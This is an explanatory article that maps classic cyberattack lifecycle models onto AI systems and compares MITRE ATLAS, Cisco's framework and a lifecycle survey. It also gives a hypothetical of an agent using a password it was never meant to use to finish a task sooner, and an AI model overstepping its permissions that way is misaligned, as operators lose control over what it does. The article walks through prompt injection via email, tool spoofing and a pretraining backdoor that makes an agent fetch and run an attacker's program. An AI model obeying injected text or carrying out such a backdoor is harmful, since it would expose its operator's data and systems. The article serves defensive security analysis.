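# Adapting cyberattack lifecycle models to autonomous AI systems

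## The stages of a cyberattack and the parts of an AI system

An attack lifecycle is the series of stages an attacker passes through, from first preparation to final effect. Security teams write these stages down to check whether they would notice an intruder at each one and whether they could stop the intrusion. Since the early 2020s, researchers and companies have extended lifecycle models to cover the data and training behind an AI model, the software in which a company deploys it, and agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, memory and permissions so that they can take actions as well as produce text. These extended models, which include MITRE ATLAS and the Unified AI Attack Lifecycle, take most of their vocabulary from older models designed for ordinary computer networks, especially the Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain.

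### The Cyber Kill Chain

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, set out the Cyber Kill Chain as a model of attacks by an "advanced persistent threat", a well-funded and trained group that tries to break into the same organisations over years, usually to steal secrets. The phrase "kill chain" was taken from US military targeting doctrine, in which a strike runs through find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and a failure at any step interrupts the whole strike. A kill chain is thus an attack lifecycle that also assumes that the stages come in a fixed order and that stopping one of them stops the attack.

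Their example is an email that Lockheed Martin's incident team caught on 3 March 2009. It was sent to five people and was about an upcoming conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). Analysts examined the attachment and worked out what the senders had done and what would have happened next.

1. *Reconnaissance* is the choice and study of a target. The senders had picked five people who had all received similar malicious email before, and had copied a genuine PDF from the AIAA's website.
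2. *Weaponization* means packing malicious code, together with a way of triggering it, into something deliverable. The senders built a PDF that held both the genuine document and an installer for a remote-access program, and hid the two with a trivial form of encryption.
3. *Delivery* brings the package to the victim. The email came from a Yahoo account in the name of someone who really worked for the AIAA.
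4. *Exploitation* sets the intruder's code running. Opening the PDF would have triggered a flaw in Adobe Acrobat which Adobe had documented on 19 February and did not patch until 10 March. The victim would have seen only the harmless document.
5. *Installation* gives the intruder a lasting hold on the machine. The installer would have saved a program called IEUpd.exe in the Internet Explorer folder, where it could pass for a browser update.
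6. *Command and control* opens a line back to the intruders. The program would have sent regular signals to their server in the form of valid web requests, and someone at the other end could then have operated the machine by hand.
7. *Actions on objectives* are whatever the intruders came for. This attack never got so far, and Hutchins and colleagues enter the stage as "N/A". Had it succeeded, the usual course would have been to collect documents, encrypt them and send them out, or to use the machine as a stepping stone to others.

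The model's most famous claim follows from this structure: "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary." The best support for it is a third email from the same campaign, on 23 March. It carried a PowerPoint file with an exploit for a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and patched it in May. The defenders still stopped the email at delivery, because they already had other details of the attack on file. The attackers had connected to their webmail from the same internet address as in an attempt on 4 March, and had reused their encryption method, installer and remote-access program.

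Breaking one link in the chain stops only one attempt, and the same attackers will return. Hutchins and colleagues show this in a seven-month worked example. In December the defenders block a delivery and discover a new exploit inside it. By March the attackers have changed their packaging and delivery route, so both defences that worked in December fail and only a later one still holds. By June the defenders have protection at most of the stages. Hutchins and colleagues therefore advise defending the whole chain.

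The 2009 case is weak evidence because it is one company's account of three failed attempts by a group that kept reusing its tools. Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers must reuse tools because an intrusion would otherwise cost too much. This assumes that new tools are expensive, which cheap automated programming could change. They also assume that a person operates the command channel. Neither assumption was odd in 2011, but both need checking before anyone applies the model to AI.

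### MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, focused instead on what attackers do after breaking in. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the model to a 2010 research programme in which MITRE staff played attackers and defenders on a closely monitored part of the organisation's own network. The exercises assumed that someone had already broken in, and both sides needed a common way to describe what real intruders do from that point on. MITRE built the first version in 2013, for Windows only, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

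In this vocabulary, a tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given point, such as staying in the system or obtaining passwords. A technique is a way of achieving it. Sub-techniques are more specific versions of a technique, and procedures are the particular ways known attackers have carried one out. Strom and colleagues give the example of APT28, a hacking group that uses PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, to get inside the Windows process that handles logins and read credentials from its memory. The tactic is access to credentials, the technique is dumping them from the operating system, and the procedure is the full series of steps APT28 takes.

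Tactics in ATT&CK are labels, and one technique can have several. An intruder who sets up a scheduled task may want it to restart their program every morning (persistence), to run that program with higher privileges than they hold (privilege escalation), or both. Neither tactic has to come first. Microsoft notes in an explainer on the Cyber Kill Chain that ATT&CK has similar stages but no linear order. Without a fixed order, ATT&CK gives a defender no reason to think that blocking one technique will end an attack, because the intruder may have another technique for the same purpose or may not need that tactic at all.

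This scheme classifies the parts of the 2009 email attack differently. The attachment is a form of phishing, under the tactic of initial access, and the web requests belong to command and control. The misleading name IEUpd.exe, which is only a detail of installation in the Kill Chain, is its own technique here because hiding from defenders is a separate goal an intruder may pursue at any point.

ATT&CK loses that promise but has a much wider base of evidence, since MITRE draws its entries from observed intrusions by many groups. In MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026, the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, along with profiles of 178 groups. The same release adds techniques that MITRE labels "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled", and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

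Strom and colleagues warn at some length against treating the catalogue as a checklist, a temptation that comes with its size. Intruders run a Windows command called ipconfig to learn about the network they have entered, so ATT&CK lists this behaviour. Administrators also run it whenever a connection fails. A security team that raised an alarm each time would get too many false alerts, and one that watched only for ipconfig would miss an intruder who got the same information through PowerShell.

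### The Unified Kill Chain

The first six of the seven stages in the Cyber Kill Chain describe how an attacker captures a first machine. The seventh covers everything afterwards, although the first machine captured in a large organisation seldom holds anything worth stealing. Pols designed a model to cover these later steps in *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. Fancy Bear is another name for APT28, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. According to Microsoft, Pols developed the model in 2017 with the university and Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, and combined elements of the Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK into 18 stages. Later editions of the model divide the stages into three groups.

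| Part of the attack | Phases of the Unified Kill Chain | Nearest stages of the Cyber Kill Chain |
|---|---|---|
| In: a first foothold | Reconnaissance, resource development, delivery, social engineering, exploitation, persistence, defense evasion, command and control | Stages 1 to 6 |
| Through: spread across the network | Pivoting, discovery, privilege escalation, execution, credential access, lateral movement | Part of stage 7 |
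| Out: the purpose of the attack | Collection, exfiltration, impact, objectives | The rest of stage 7 |

The middle row is the main addition. Suppose the 2009 email had worked and the intruders controlled one employee's computer. They would first use it as a relay to reach internal systems that are not connected to the internet (pivoting) and find out what is there (discovery). They would then try to gain administrator rights, run further programs, collect passwords, and use those passwords to log in to the next machine (lateral movement). They might repeat this loop many times before reaching the engineering files. The phases in the last row begin only then. The intruders would gather the files, send them out, and perhaps alter or destroy something on the way, to serve the operation's larger aim.

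Pols's Unified Kill Chain presents an attack as a chain of phases in a typical order, but allows attackers to skip or repeat phases. It is more detailed than Lockheed Martin's model and far less detailed than ATT&CK, which has hundreds of techniques. It also needs updating when ATT&CK changes. According to MITRE's *Updates* for April 2026, ATT&CK has since split its defense evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, so the Unified Kill Chain's defense evasion phase no longer matches a single tactic.

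### What there is to attack in an AI system

An AI system runs on ordinary computers, and every attack described so far works against those. It also has parts that the office network of 2009 did not. A company might, for example, build an assistant on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more. The assistant reads staff email, searches company documents and books travel.

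Two parts of the system exist before the company switches it on. The first is the training data, which includes the text the model originally learned from, much of it from the public web, and any further examples the company used to adapt it. Anyone who can write to those sources has some chance of influencing the model. The second is the weights, the billions of numbers that store the results of training. An attacker who copies the weights has the model without paying to develop it, and one who alters them and passes the file on changes the model for everyone who downloads that file.

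The application around the model is conventional software with conventional bugs. It assembles the model's input, starting with the operator's standing instructions, and determines what happens to the output. Much of the input comes from retrieval sources, which are the documents, web pages or mailboxes that the application searches when it receives a question. Many systems also keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions. Memory gives an attacker a new route to persistence, because one malicious sentence in the notes can return in every later session without any installed program.

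The last part is the tools that the assistant can call to, for example, send an email, run code or pay for a ticket, along with the credentials (passwords and access keys) those tools need. These determine the most damage an attack can do. A deceived model with no tools produces bad text, which may still mislead the person who reads it, but if the model has credentials for a mailbox and a payment card, the attacker can use both.

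Three kinds of attack on these parts recur throughout the field.

*Prompt injection* is text that a model treats as an instruction against its operator's wishes. It is possible because the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents all reach the model as text in one input, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. The injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model. It is indirect when it is in content that the model reads while working, in which case the attacker needs no account on the system. For example, an email to the travel assistant might include a line telling it to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address.

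*Data poisoning* means placing harmful material in data that a model learns from or retrieves. The damage is much easier to undo when the model only retrieves the material. If someone has planted a false document in the company's files, deleting it and whatever the assistant has copied from it solves the problem. Training on the document spreads its effect through the model's weights, so deleting it afterwards does not change the trained model.

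A *backdoor* is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an unusual phrase. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound programs unless a request contains that phrase. Ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or tampering directly with the weights. Hutchins and colleagues use the word in its older network security sense, to mean a program, such as IEUpd.exe, that lets an intruder back into a machine.

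Any of these attacks can succeed without a software flaw like the one in Adobe Acrobat, but the older models still partly cover them. Hutchins and colleagues allowed that attackers might "exploit the users themselves" at the exploitation stage, and an assistant that obeys a stranger's email resembles a deceived employee more than a faulty PDF reader. The older models fit attacks on training less well, because the attacker may do all the work months before the victim has a system to break into. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues noted in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023) that MITRE had modelled the tactics in ATLAS closely on those in ATT&CK, and they recommended adding tactics specific to AI, such as compromising training pipelines.

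### Target, tool and actor

In the attacks described so far, the AI system has been the target. It can also have two other roles in an attack, and frameworks with similar names often address different roles.

Ee and colleagues distinguish techniques that attack AI models, where AI is the *target*, from techniques that use AI models to harm other people and systems, where AI is a human attacker's *tool*. They say the first kind has an "effect on model" and the second an "effect on world". The breach in Mexico that MITRE has added to ATT&CK is of the second kind. In 2023 Ee and colleagues found that existing threat catalogues typically dealt with attacks on models, and they proposed a companion catalogue of malicious uses. Its entries would be based partly on real cases and partly on what research suggests is possible, a looser standard than that of ATT&CK, which is based on observed intrusions.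 They also advised the new catalogue's owners to consider limiting public access, because it might instruct attackers.

In the remaining role, *actor*, an AI system carries out an intrusion that no human attacker ordered. For instance, an agent with a legitimate task might use a password it was never meant to use because that would get the job done sooner. All the models above fit this case poorly. Strom and colleagues describe ATT&CK as concerned with external adversaries, and the Cyber Kill Chain begins with an outsider choosing a victim and preparing a weapon. An agent that its operator installed is already inside and holds valid credentials, so there may be no delivery to block and no break-in to detect. Ee and colleagues name the exclusive focus on adversarial actors as a limitation of the threat-based approach.

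An AI system can have more than one role in the same event. When an injected email makes the travel assistant send out invoices, the assistant is first the target and then the tool. It is not an actor in the sense used here, because a person wanted the result and initiated it. If the assistant had sent the invoices through its own misjudgement, the company's logs might look much the same, with the same account, files and outgoing message. The remedies would differ because there would be no attacker to shut out.

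The word "lifecycle" is also ambiguous. Ee and colleagues use it only for the development lifecycle, the stages in which a developer builds and runs an AI system, from data collection through training and deployment to operation and updates. They discuss kill chains separately, as a threat-based approach. Other writers use "AI attack lifecycle" for the attacker's stages, so readers have to check whose stages a framework lists as well as which role it gives to the AI.

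## What a lifecycle threat model for AI contains

A lifecycle threat model describes, stage by stage, who could attack an AI system, how, and to what effect. Some authors use the stages of an attack, and others use the stages of the system's development. A model meant to unify the subject needs both sets of stages.

### Attack stages and development stages

The attack stages are those of the older models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, calls the whole series the "cyberattack chain". Papers differ in how finely they divide the development lifecycle. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) has three stages (assembling a dataset, training, and deployment), while *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) has five, with testing and maintenance as separate stages. Developers also repeat stages. *Threat Modeling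 for AI* notes that analyzing the model during training may reveal a need for more data, which sends developers back to the first stage. A company that adapts a bought model has to collect data and train on a smaller scale, so its assistant depends on two sets of training data, and the company has probably seen only its own.

A defender needs both the list of attack stages and the list of development stages. A false note in an assistant's memory and a backdoor in the model's weights both give an attacker persistence, but an administrator can't simply delete the backdoor as they could the note. Because the attack stage is the same in both cases, the defender needs to know the development stage to choose the right repair. A list of development stages can show a company that someone might poison its training data, but not what the attacker would do next with the poisoned model or where the company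 would get another chance to stop them.

The grid below therefore uses one list for its rows and the other for its columns. It simplifies each list to three stages and fills six cells with attacks on an assistant that reads email and has tools.

| | Data collection | Training and packaging | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The attacker edits a public web page that the developer's crawler will copy | The attacker uploads a model file to a public hub, with hidden code that runs when someone loads it | The attacker sends an email that contains instructions for the assistant |
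| Persistence | | The model learns a backdoor and keeps it through later testing | The assistant saves a false instruction in its memory |
| Effect | | | The assistant forwards invoices to an outside address |

Attacks can also fall in the empty cells. A thief who copies the training set has reached the final effect during data collection. The more troublesome attacks move across the grid as well as down it. Suppose the edited web page contains text that teaches the model to obey any instruction accompanied by an odd phrase. The attacker enters during data collection, persists through training, and obtains the invoices months later by putting the phrase in an email. A different organisation may be responsible for each of the three columns, with one compiling the dataset, another training the model and a third running the assistant. The company running the assistant bears the loss, and it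 may have no record of what happened before it bought the model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, treats this delay between inserting malicious material and activating it as a recurring property of such attacks.

Published work combines the two lists to varying degrees. The UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* assesses the vulnerabilities at each stage of development. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for machine learning, sets the attacker's progress beside the development process. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) uses MITRE ATLAS to classify attacks on MLOps, the tools and routines companies use to build, deploy and update machine-learning models. Stage models made for agents, such as NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain and the four stages in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), deal mainly with systems already in operation.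 *AgentWard* (2026) uses "lifecycle" in a different sense, to mean the cycle of initialization, input, memory, decision and execution that an agent goes through while doing a task.

Searches of the web, the news and preprint servers for the Unified AI Attack Lifecycle and variants of that name found no publication that introduces it or lists its stages, though the name suggests such a combination. MITRE, Cisco and two researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute have documented their frameworks well enough to compare.

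### The tactics in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, catalogues tactics and techniques used against AI systems and is modeled on ATT&CK. Secondary accounts differ on how much it borrows. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, gives the number of tactics inherited from ATT&CK as 14 in a table but 13 in the text below it.

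Version 2026.07 of ATLAS, which MITRE publishes as a data file, has 16 tactics. Fourteen reference a corresponding tactic in ATT&CK, and the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, do not. The table lists all 16 roughly in the order an intruder might need them.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the victim's AI systems and research |
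| Resource Development | Obtain models, accounts or infrastructure to use in the attack |
| Initial Access | Get into the system that contains the AI |
| AI Model Access (ATLAS only) | Get some way of studying the model or giving it input |
| Execution | Run malicious code hidden in AI files or other software |
| Persistence | Keep access, often by leaving poisoned data or an altered model behind |
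| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection by security software that uses AI |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Find out what the AI environment contains |
| Lateral Movement | Reach other systems, such as model registries and training pipelines |
| Collection | Gather models, data and related information |
| AI Attack Staging (ATLAS only) | Prepare an attack tailored to the target model |
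| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised AI systems and direct them |
| Exfiltration | Get AI files or information about the system out |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy AI systems and data, or erode confidence in them |

AI Model Access is a separate tactic because an attacker can harm a model without breaking into any computer. MITRE counts several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model's internals to querying it through a public interface or using a product that contains it. MITRE also includes access to the physical environment where the model's data comes from, so someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has some access to the model in every car whose camera sees it.

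In AI Attack Staging, the attacker prepares the attack. An attacker who cannot see inside the victim's model can train or download a similar one, called a proxy model, and try inputs on it until one produces the wrong answer. They then send that input to the victim. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it difficult to mitigate. Defenders had the same trouble with weaponization in the Cyber Kill Chain because it also takes place on the attacker's own machines.

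The same tactic also includes poisoning the target model, which differs because the attacker has to reach the victim's model or its training data, and the victim could in principle notice. ATLAS groups the two activities because it classifies techniques by purpose. It has no separate axis for development stages, so an attack on training appears under whichever tactic it serves. Poisoned data comes under AI Attack Staging when it prepares a later attack and under Persistence when it keeps the attacker in the system. A data engineer who wanted to find every threat to a training set would have to search several parts of the catalogue.

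Some of the tactics that ATLAS borrows from ATT&CK change meaning. In ATT&CK, defense evasion covers hiding from defenders by any method. In ATLAS, MITRE defines it as avoiding "AI-enabled security software", such as a malware detector that uses machine learning, so the AI under attack is the defender's own security tool. MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic in two in April 2026, but ATLAS version 2026.07 still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, so the tactics no longer match one to one.

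ATLAS has come to cover more of ordinary intrusion over time. According to the dates in the file, MITRE created the entries for Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025. An attacker has little use for these against an image classifier that only returns labels, but they matter once an AI system has permissions, passwords and connections to other systems, as agents do.

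In its Lateral Movement entry, MITRE calls agents a valuable target because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. It also labels techniques by the kind of system concerned: "Predictive AI", "Generative AI", "Agentic AI" or "Enterprise". The technique of acquiring public AI artifacts, such as models and datasets, has all three AI labels because an attacker can use the artifacts against any of these AI systems. A company that runs agents can use the labels to filter the catalogue, but they do not describe how an attack on an agent unfolds. The same label covers a coding assistant on one laptop and a fleet of agents with access to a bank's payment system.

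ATLAS also differs from ATT&CK in its standard of evidence. MITRE gives each technique a maturity label, such as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". A narrower technique can have a lower label than the broader one it falls under. For example, MITRE marks acquiring public AI artifacts as realized, but acquiring datasets only as demonstrated. Similarly, it marks searching open technical databases as demonstrated, but searching journals and conference proceedings, one way of doing this, only as feasible. A security team that looked only at the broader entries would overestimate the maturity MITRE assigns to some of the narrower ones.

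### Sorting attacks by objective

Cisco published a larger scheme in December 2025, in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025). It classifies attacks on four levels. The top level has 19 objectives, which Chang and colleagues define as the attacker's ultimate goals or motives. The lower levels are techniques (40), subtechniques (112) and procedures, which mean much the same as in ATT&CK. They do not count procedures because there are too many and they change too fast.

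For example, "Trusted Agent Spoofing" is a subtechnique under Objective 3, which is masquerading, obfuscation or impersonation. An attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's legitimate database tool, but with higher priority. Agents that call the database by name then reach the attacker's tool, which can copy their queries or alter the answers. The procedure would be the specific code and registration steps used in a particular attack.

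The example also shows a weakness in the scheme, whose 19 objectives mix ends with means. An attacker who impersonates a database tool presumably wants the data, so impersonation is a step toward a goal, like many ATT&CK tactics. Privilege escalation, which is also on Cisco's list, is another such step, but sabotage could be an attacker's ultimate goal.

Cisco also assigns each technique to one main objective, whereas ATT&CK allows a technique to appear under several tactics. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some techniques serve more than one objective. They put detection evasion under supply chain compromise but note that it can help with nearly all the other objectives. They put prompt injection that spreads among several agents under goal hijacking but say that it also enables data theft. They advise organisations to choose the objectives that matter most to them and test the techniques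 that serve those. A firm that worried only about data theft and followed the numbering would skip multi-agent prompt injection, unless it read the notes and redid the mapping.

How far the framework follows a lifecycle is debatable. Chang and colleagues call it "lifecycle-aware" and describe a development lifecycle that runs from data collection through training, deployment and operation to incident response. But each technique's number encodes its objective, not its development stage, and the objectives aren't in an order that an attacker would follow. Development stages are easier to see in a separate list of 22 supply chain threats, which include altered training labels, tampered weights, and software packages whose names differ by a letter from those of trusted ones. A second list has 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data.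 Both lists refer back to the main objectives and techniques. Overall, the framework is a classification of attacks with lifecycle information attached, which is useful for planning tests but does not show how one attack leads to another.

Cisco's comparison with other frameworks is more generous. Chang and colleagues rate five sets of guidance on seven dimensions, including content safety, lifecycle scope and supply chain, and only their framework gets "Yes" on all seven. ATLAS gets "Yes" only for AI security, "Partial" for lifecycle scope and supply chain, and "No" for multi-agent systems and tools. The "No" was harsh when Cisco published it, because MITRE had added agents to its Lateral Movement tactic by early November 2025. It is harder to defend now that ATLAS labels techniques for agentic AI. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. The web version, *Integrated AI Security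 and Safety Framework*, appears under the heading of AI Defense, a product Cisco sells.

### Development stages as security boundaries

The third framework starts from the columns of the grid. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts the research literature into eight stages and treats each as both a period of time and a security boundary, which here means a place where a system accepts something from outside and begins to rely on it. The table gives the stages, with one typical failure and some of the survey's listed controls for each.

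| Stage | What can go wrong | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Private records or an attacker's documents enter the training data | Records of where data came from; scans for poisoning |
| Pretraining (the main training on a large corpus) | The model memorises rare text or learns a backdoor | Removal of duplicates; tests for memorised text |
| Post-training alignment (further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones) | Poisoned examples or careless retraining weaken the refusals | Repeated safety tests after each change |
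| Packaging and supply chain | Someone tampers with weights, add-ons or loading code | Digital signatures; loading in an isolated environment |
| Retrieval and memory | A retrieved document contains instructions, or one user's notes reach another | Source labels; separate memories |
| Prompting and inference | A user's prompt gets round safety rules or extracts hidden instructions | Checks on output; limits on request rates |
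| Tool and agent execution | An agent performs an unauthorised action | Minimal permissions; human approval |
| Deployment and maintenance | Weak monitoring or an insecure update lets an attack go unnoticed | Anomaly detection; access control; incident response |

Natanzi and Tang argue that the usual names for attacks are too vague without this information. "Poisoning" could refer to training data, a retrieved document, a tool description or an entry in a monitoring log, and each needs a different response. They also apply this argument to privacy. A company might protect privacy at the pretraining boundary by training its model so carefully that it memorises no personal records. But privacy can still fail at the retrieval boundary. If the assistant can search the personnel files and does not check who is asking, any employee can look up a colleague's salary.

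Only some of the eight are stages that follow one another, such as data collection, the two kinds of training, and packaging. Retrieval, prompting and tool use are parts of a running application and may all happen within a few seconds of one conversation, many times a day. The term "application stack" in the survey's title allows for this, but the order of the table is therefore not the order of an attack.

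The survey also describes attackers in more detail than the other two frameworks do. Natanzi and Tang divide them into seven types by what they can access. The weakest can only type prompts and read the answers. A more persistent type sends many queries and refines them based on the responses. Another controls outside content that the system may later read, such as a web page or a support ticket. Three more can influence training data, supply material for fine-tuning, or tamper with model files and software packages. The last is an insider with access to logs, prompts or settings. A real attacker can change from one type to another. In their example, an attacker starts as an ordinary user, poisons a public web page, waits for the system to retrieve it, and then uses the agent's behaviour to gain further access.

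To compare risks, Natanzi and Tang describe a deployment as S = (M, C, D, T, A, H). For an assistant that books business travel, M is the model and C is the process that assembles its input. D is the data the assistant can reach, such as mailboxes and company documents, T is its tools, and A is the authority the company has delegated to it, including any authority to spend money. H is human oversight, meaning the people who approve its actions and respond when something goes wrong. A public chatbot without tools has nothing under T and very little under A. Natanzi and Tang give such a chatbot medium priority and an agent with email, calendar and browser access high priority, even if both use the same model.

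They then write risk as R = f(E, F, I, D, O), where E is exposure, F is feasibility for the attacker, I is impact, D is defence maturity (a different D from the one above) and O is observability, or how well the organisation could reconstruct events afterwards. Because they do not specify f, two teams could agree on all five inputs and still disagree about which system to repair first, so the formula is best read as a checklist.

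The survey doesn't track the attacker's progress. It has no stage equivalent to reconnaissance or lateral movement, so it supplies only the grid's columns, and ATLAS supplies only the rows. Crossing the 16 tactics with the eight stages would produce 128 cells, many of them empty or far-fetched, and filling them in would take judgement that neither framework provides. The survey would also be a poor guide to which cells deserve the most attention. Natanzi and Tang began with a set of known papers and followed their citations, with the stated aim of organising the literature rather than covering it exhaustively. Their stages show what researchers have studied, which may differ a good deal from what attackers do most.

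### Content safety, controls and governance

Each framework has material that the others leave out or treat only briefly. For Cisco, this material is content safety, the prevention of harmful text, images, audio and video. Chang and colleagues list 25 categories of harmful content in five groups. The largest group has 16 categories, from profanity to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other categories include unauthorised medical advice and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. ATLAS has no such list, and Natanzi and Tang name safety and fairness as goals but do not list types of harmful content.

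Hate speech and stolen passwords go in one framework because attackers link them. Someone may use prompt injection to get past a content filter and extract private training data in the same attempt. A combined framework also gives testers a natural exercise, which is to try every known method of bypassing safeguards on every category of forbidden content. However, the resulting catalogue is much less uniform. For example, when a chatbot gives bad medical advice in response to a sincere question, there is no attacker, technique or attack stage to record.

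Natanzi and Tang's survey has the most complete coverage of controls. It lists defences for every stage and distinguishes deterministic controls from probabilistic ones. Deterministic controls are rules outside the model, such as a list of permitted network addresses or a mailbox that the agent can read but not send from. Probabilistic controls depend on a model judging correctly, such as a filter that tries to recognise malicious instructions. Natanzi and Tang prefer deterministic controls wherever a rule can express the requirement. In Cisco's report, Chang and colleagues write that each objective can have preventive, detective and corrective controls. They admit that their first release does not cover these comprehensively, although they point to mitigations for the MCP and supply chain threats.

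A control may also belong to more than one stage. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, deliberately repeats some controls in several phases, such as establishing where data came from, because developers have to apply them differently each time. For example, developers can establish and record the origin of a training set once, but the origin of a retrieved web page has to be checked when the assistant reads it. A table with one row per stage can make the later check look like a repeat of one already done.

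Two documents cover governance, in different senses. Chang and colleagues connect their objectives to law. They relate goal hijacking, in which someone redirects an AI system to serve the attacker's goals, to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime's articles on illegal access, data interference and system interference. Natanzi and Tang say the organisation running the system should decide who owns each risk, who reviews a new tool before an agent receives it, and what to do after an incident. They point out that a repair may involve a prompt, a memory entry, a tool permission or a whole model version, so the response team needs the authority to change all of these. That is a practical reason to settle responsibility for every column of the grid in advance, especially where different companies control different columns.

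The survey also adds "agency control" to the usual aims of security, meaning that an AI system must not exceed its user's intent, the privileges of its tools or the organisation's policy. This aim can fail without an attacker, so Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or that an accident can trigger. ATLAS does not cover accidental failures, because MITRE begins the description of every tactic with what "the adversary" is trying to do. Cisco's objectives are also attackers' goals, and its content categories cover harmful output but not harmful actions.

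*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a report on detecting AI systems outside human control, lists the ATT&CK tactics that an agent already inside a company can skip: reconnaissance, resource development and initial access. It recommends checking whether the agent's authorised actions are proportionate to its task, a test that works equally well when an attacker's email has misled the agent.

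## Attacks that begin before a model is deployed

Like any agent a company has installed, a model with a backdoor is already inside the company's systems, but an attacker has tampered with it, perhaps months earlier and at a different company. The attacker inserts the backdoor during data collection, training or packaging. It has no visible effect until activation, when the model encounters the trigger.

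The email attack of 2009 had no such gap. Opening the PDF would have started the intrusion at once, and the team that caught the email worked for the company under attack. With a backdoor, detection and response involve several organisations. Whoever compiles a dataset from the web could notice odd documents but loses little by missing them. The developer could notice the attack when it filters the data and tests the model. The company that deploys the model bears the loss. If its investigators suspect a backdoor, they need the developer's training data records, which may be a year old or may never have existed.

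In *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, T Y and Nath (2026) distinguish between weaknesses that an agent inherits from its underlying model and those that emerge when designers add memory, tools or other agents. Poisoned training data creates an inherited weakness, so a single insertion may put the same backdoor in every product built on the model.

The gap also disadvantages the attacker, who can't be sure which developers will copy the text, whether a filter will remove it, whether later training will erase its effect, or who will use the model. An attacker who wants a particular firm's invoices this month would probably do better with a phishing email.

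### One backdoor through the kill chain

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that can be traced through all seven stages of the Cyber Kill Chain. They added poisoned documents to a model's pretraining data, then used only clean data to train the model into an agent that types commands on a computer. When the agent encounters the backdoor's trigger, it runs a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker's server.

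They tried two triggers. One is a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other is a company's name in a folder path, which an employee may include in an ordinary request. The table follows an attack that uses the second trigger.

| Stage | What happens | Does the stage keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker finds out which public sources developers copy and which folder names the target is likely to use | Changes: they need no knowledge of the model or access to the target's network |
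| Weaponization | The attacker writes documents that link the trigger to the command | Changes: the documents do nothing until a developer trains on them |
| Delivery | The developer's crawler copies the documents, and later the target installs the model | Changes: the developer and the target each carry out part of it |
| Exploitation | An employee mentions the folder, and the agent runs the command | Keeps its meaning, but comes after installation and needs no software flaw |
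| Installation | Training stores the link between trigger and command in the weights | Changes: it happens at the developer, and leaves no separate program to find |
| Command and control | The downloaded program can open a line to the attacker | Absent while the backdoor is dormant, then much as before |
| Actions on objectives | The attacker steals or damages files | Keeps its meaning |

The term "delivery" understates the developer's role in the attack. In the experiment, the backdoor had little visible effect after the first round of training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives its requests. The developer's own fine-tuning on clean examples taught the model that format, and the backdoor then took effect. A test between the two steps could easily have missed the backdoor, even if the testers had known the trigger.

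The attacker also keeps some control over a model they can no longer reach, because the command always contacts the same address and they can replace the program stored there at any time. A cruder backdoor, such as one that makes a model write gibberish, doesn't need to communicate with the attacker, so that attack has no command-and-control stage.

Once the agent runs the command, events on the target's computers look much as they would have in 2009. The company can notice an agent downloading a program from an unfamiliar server without knowing the trigger. Hu and colleagues consider checking the agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean training data, which the company could not do.

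### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data could plant several kinds of backdoor. If an attack's success depends on that share, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more text. An attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to make up 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion.

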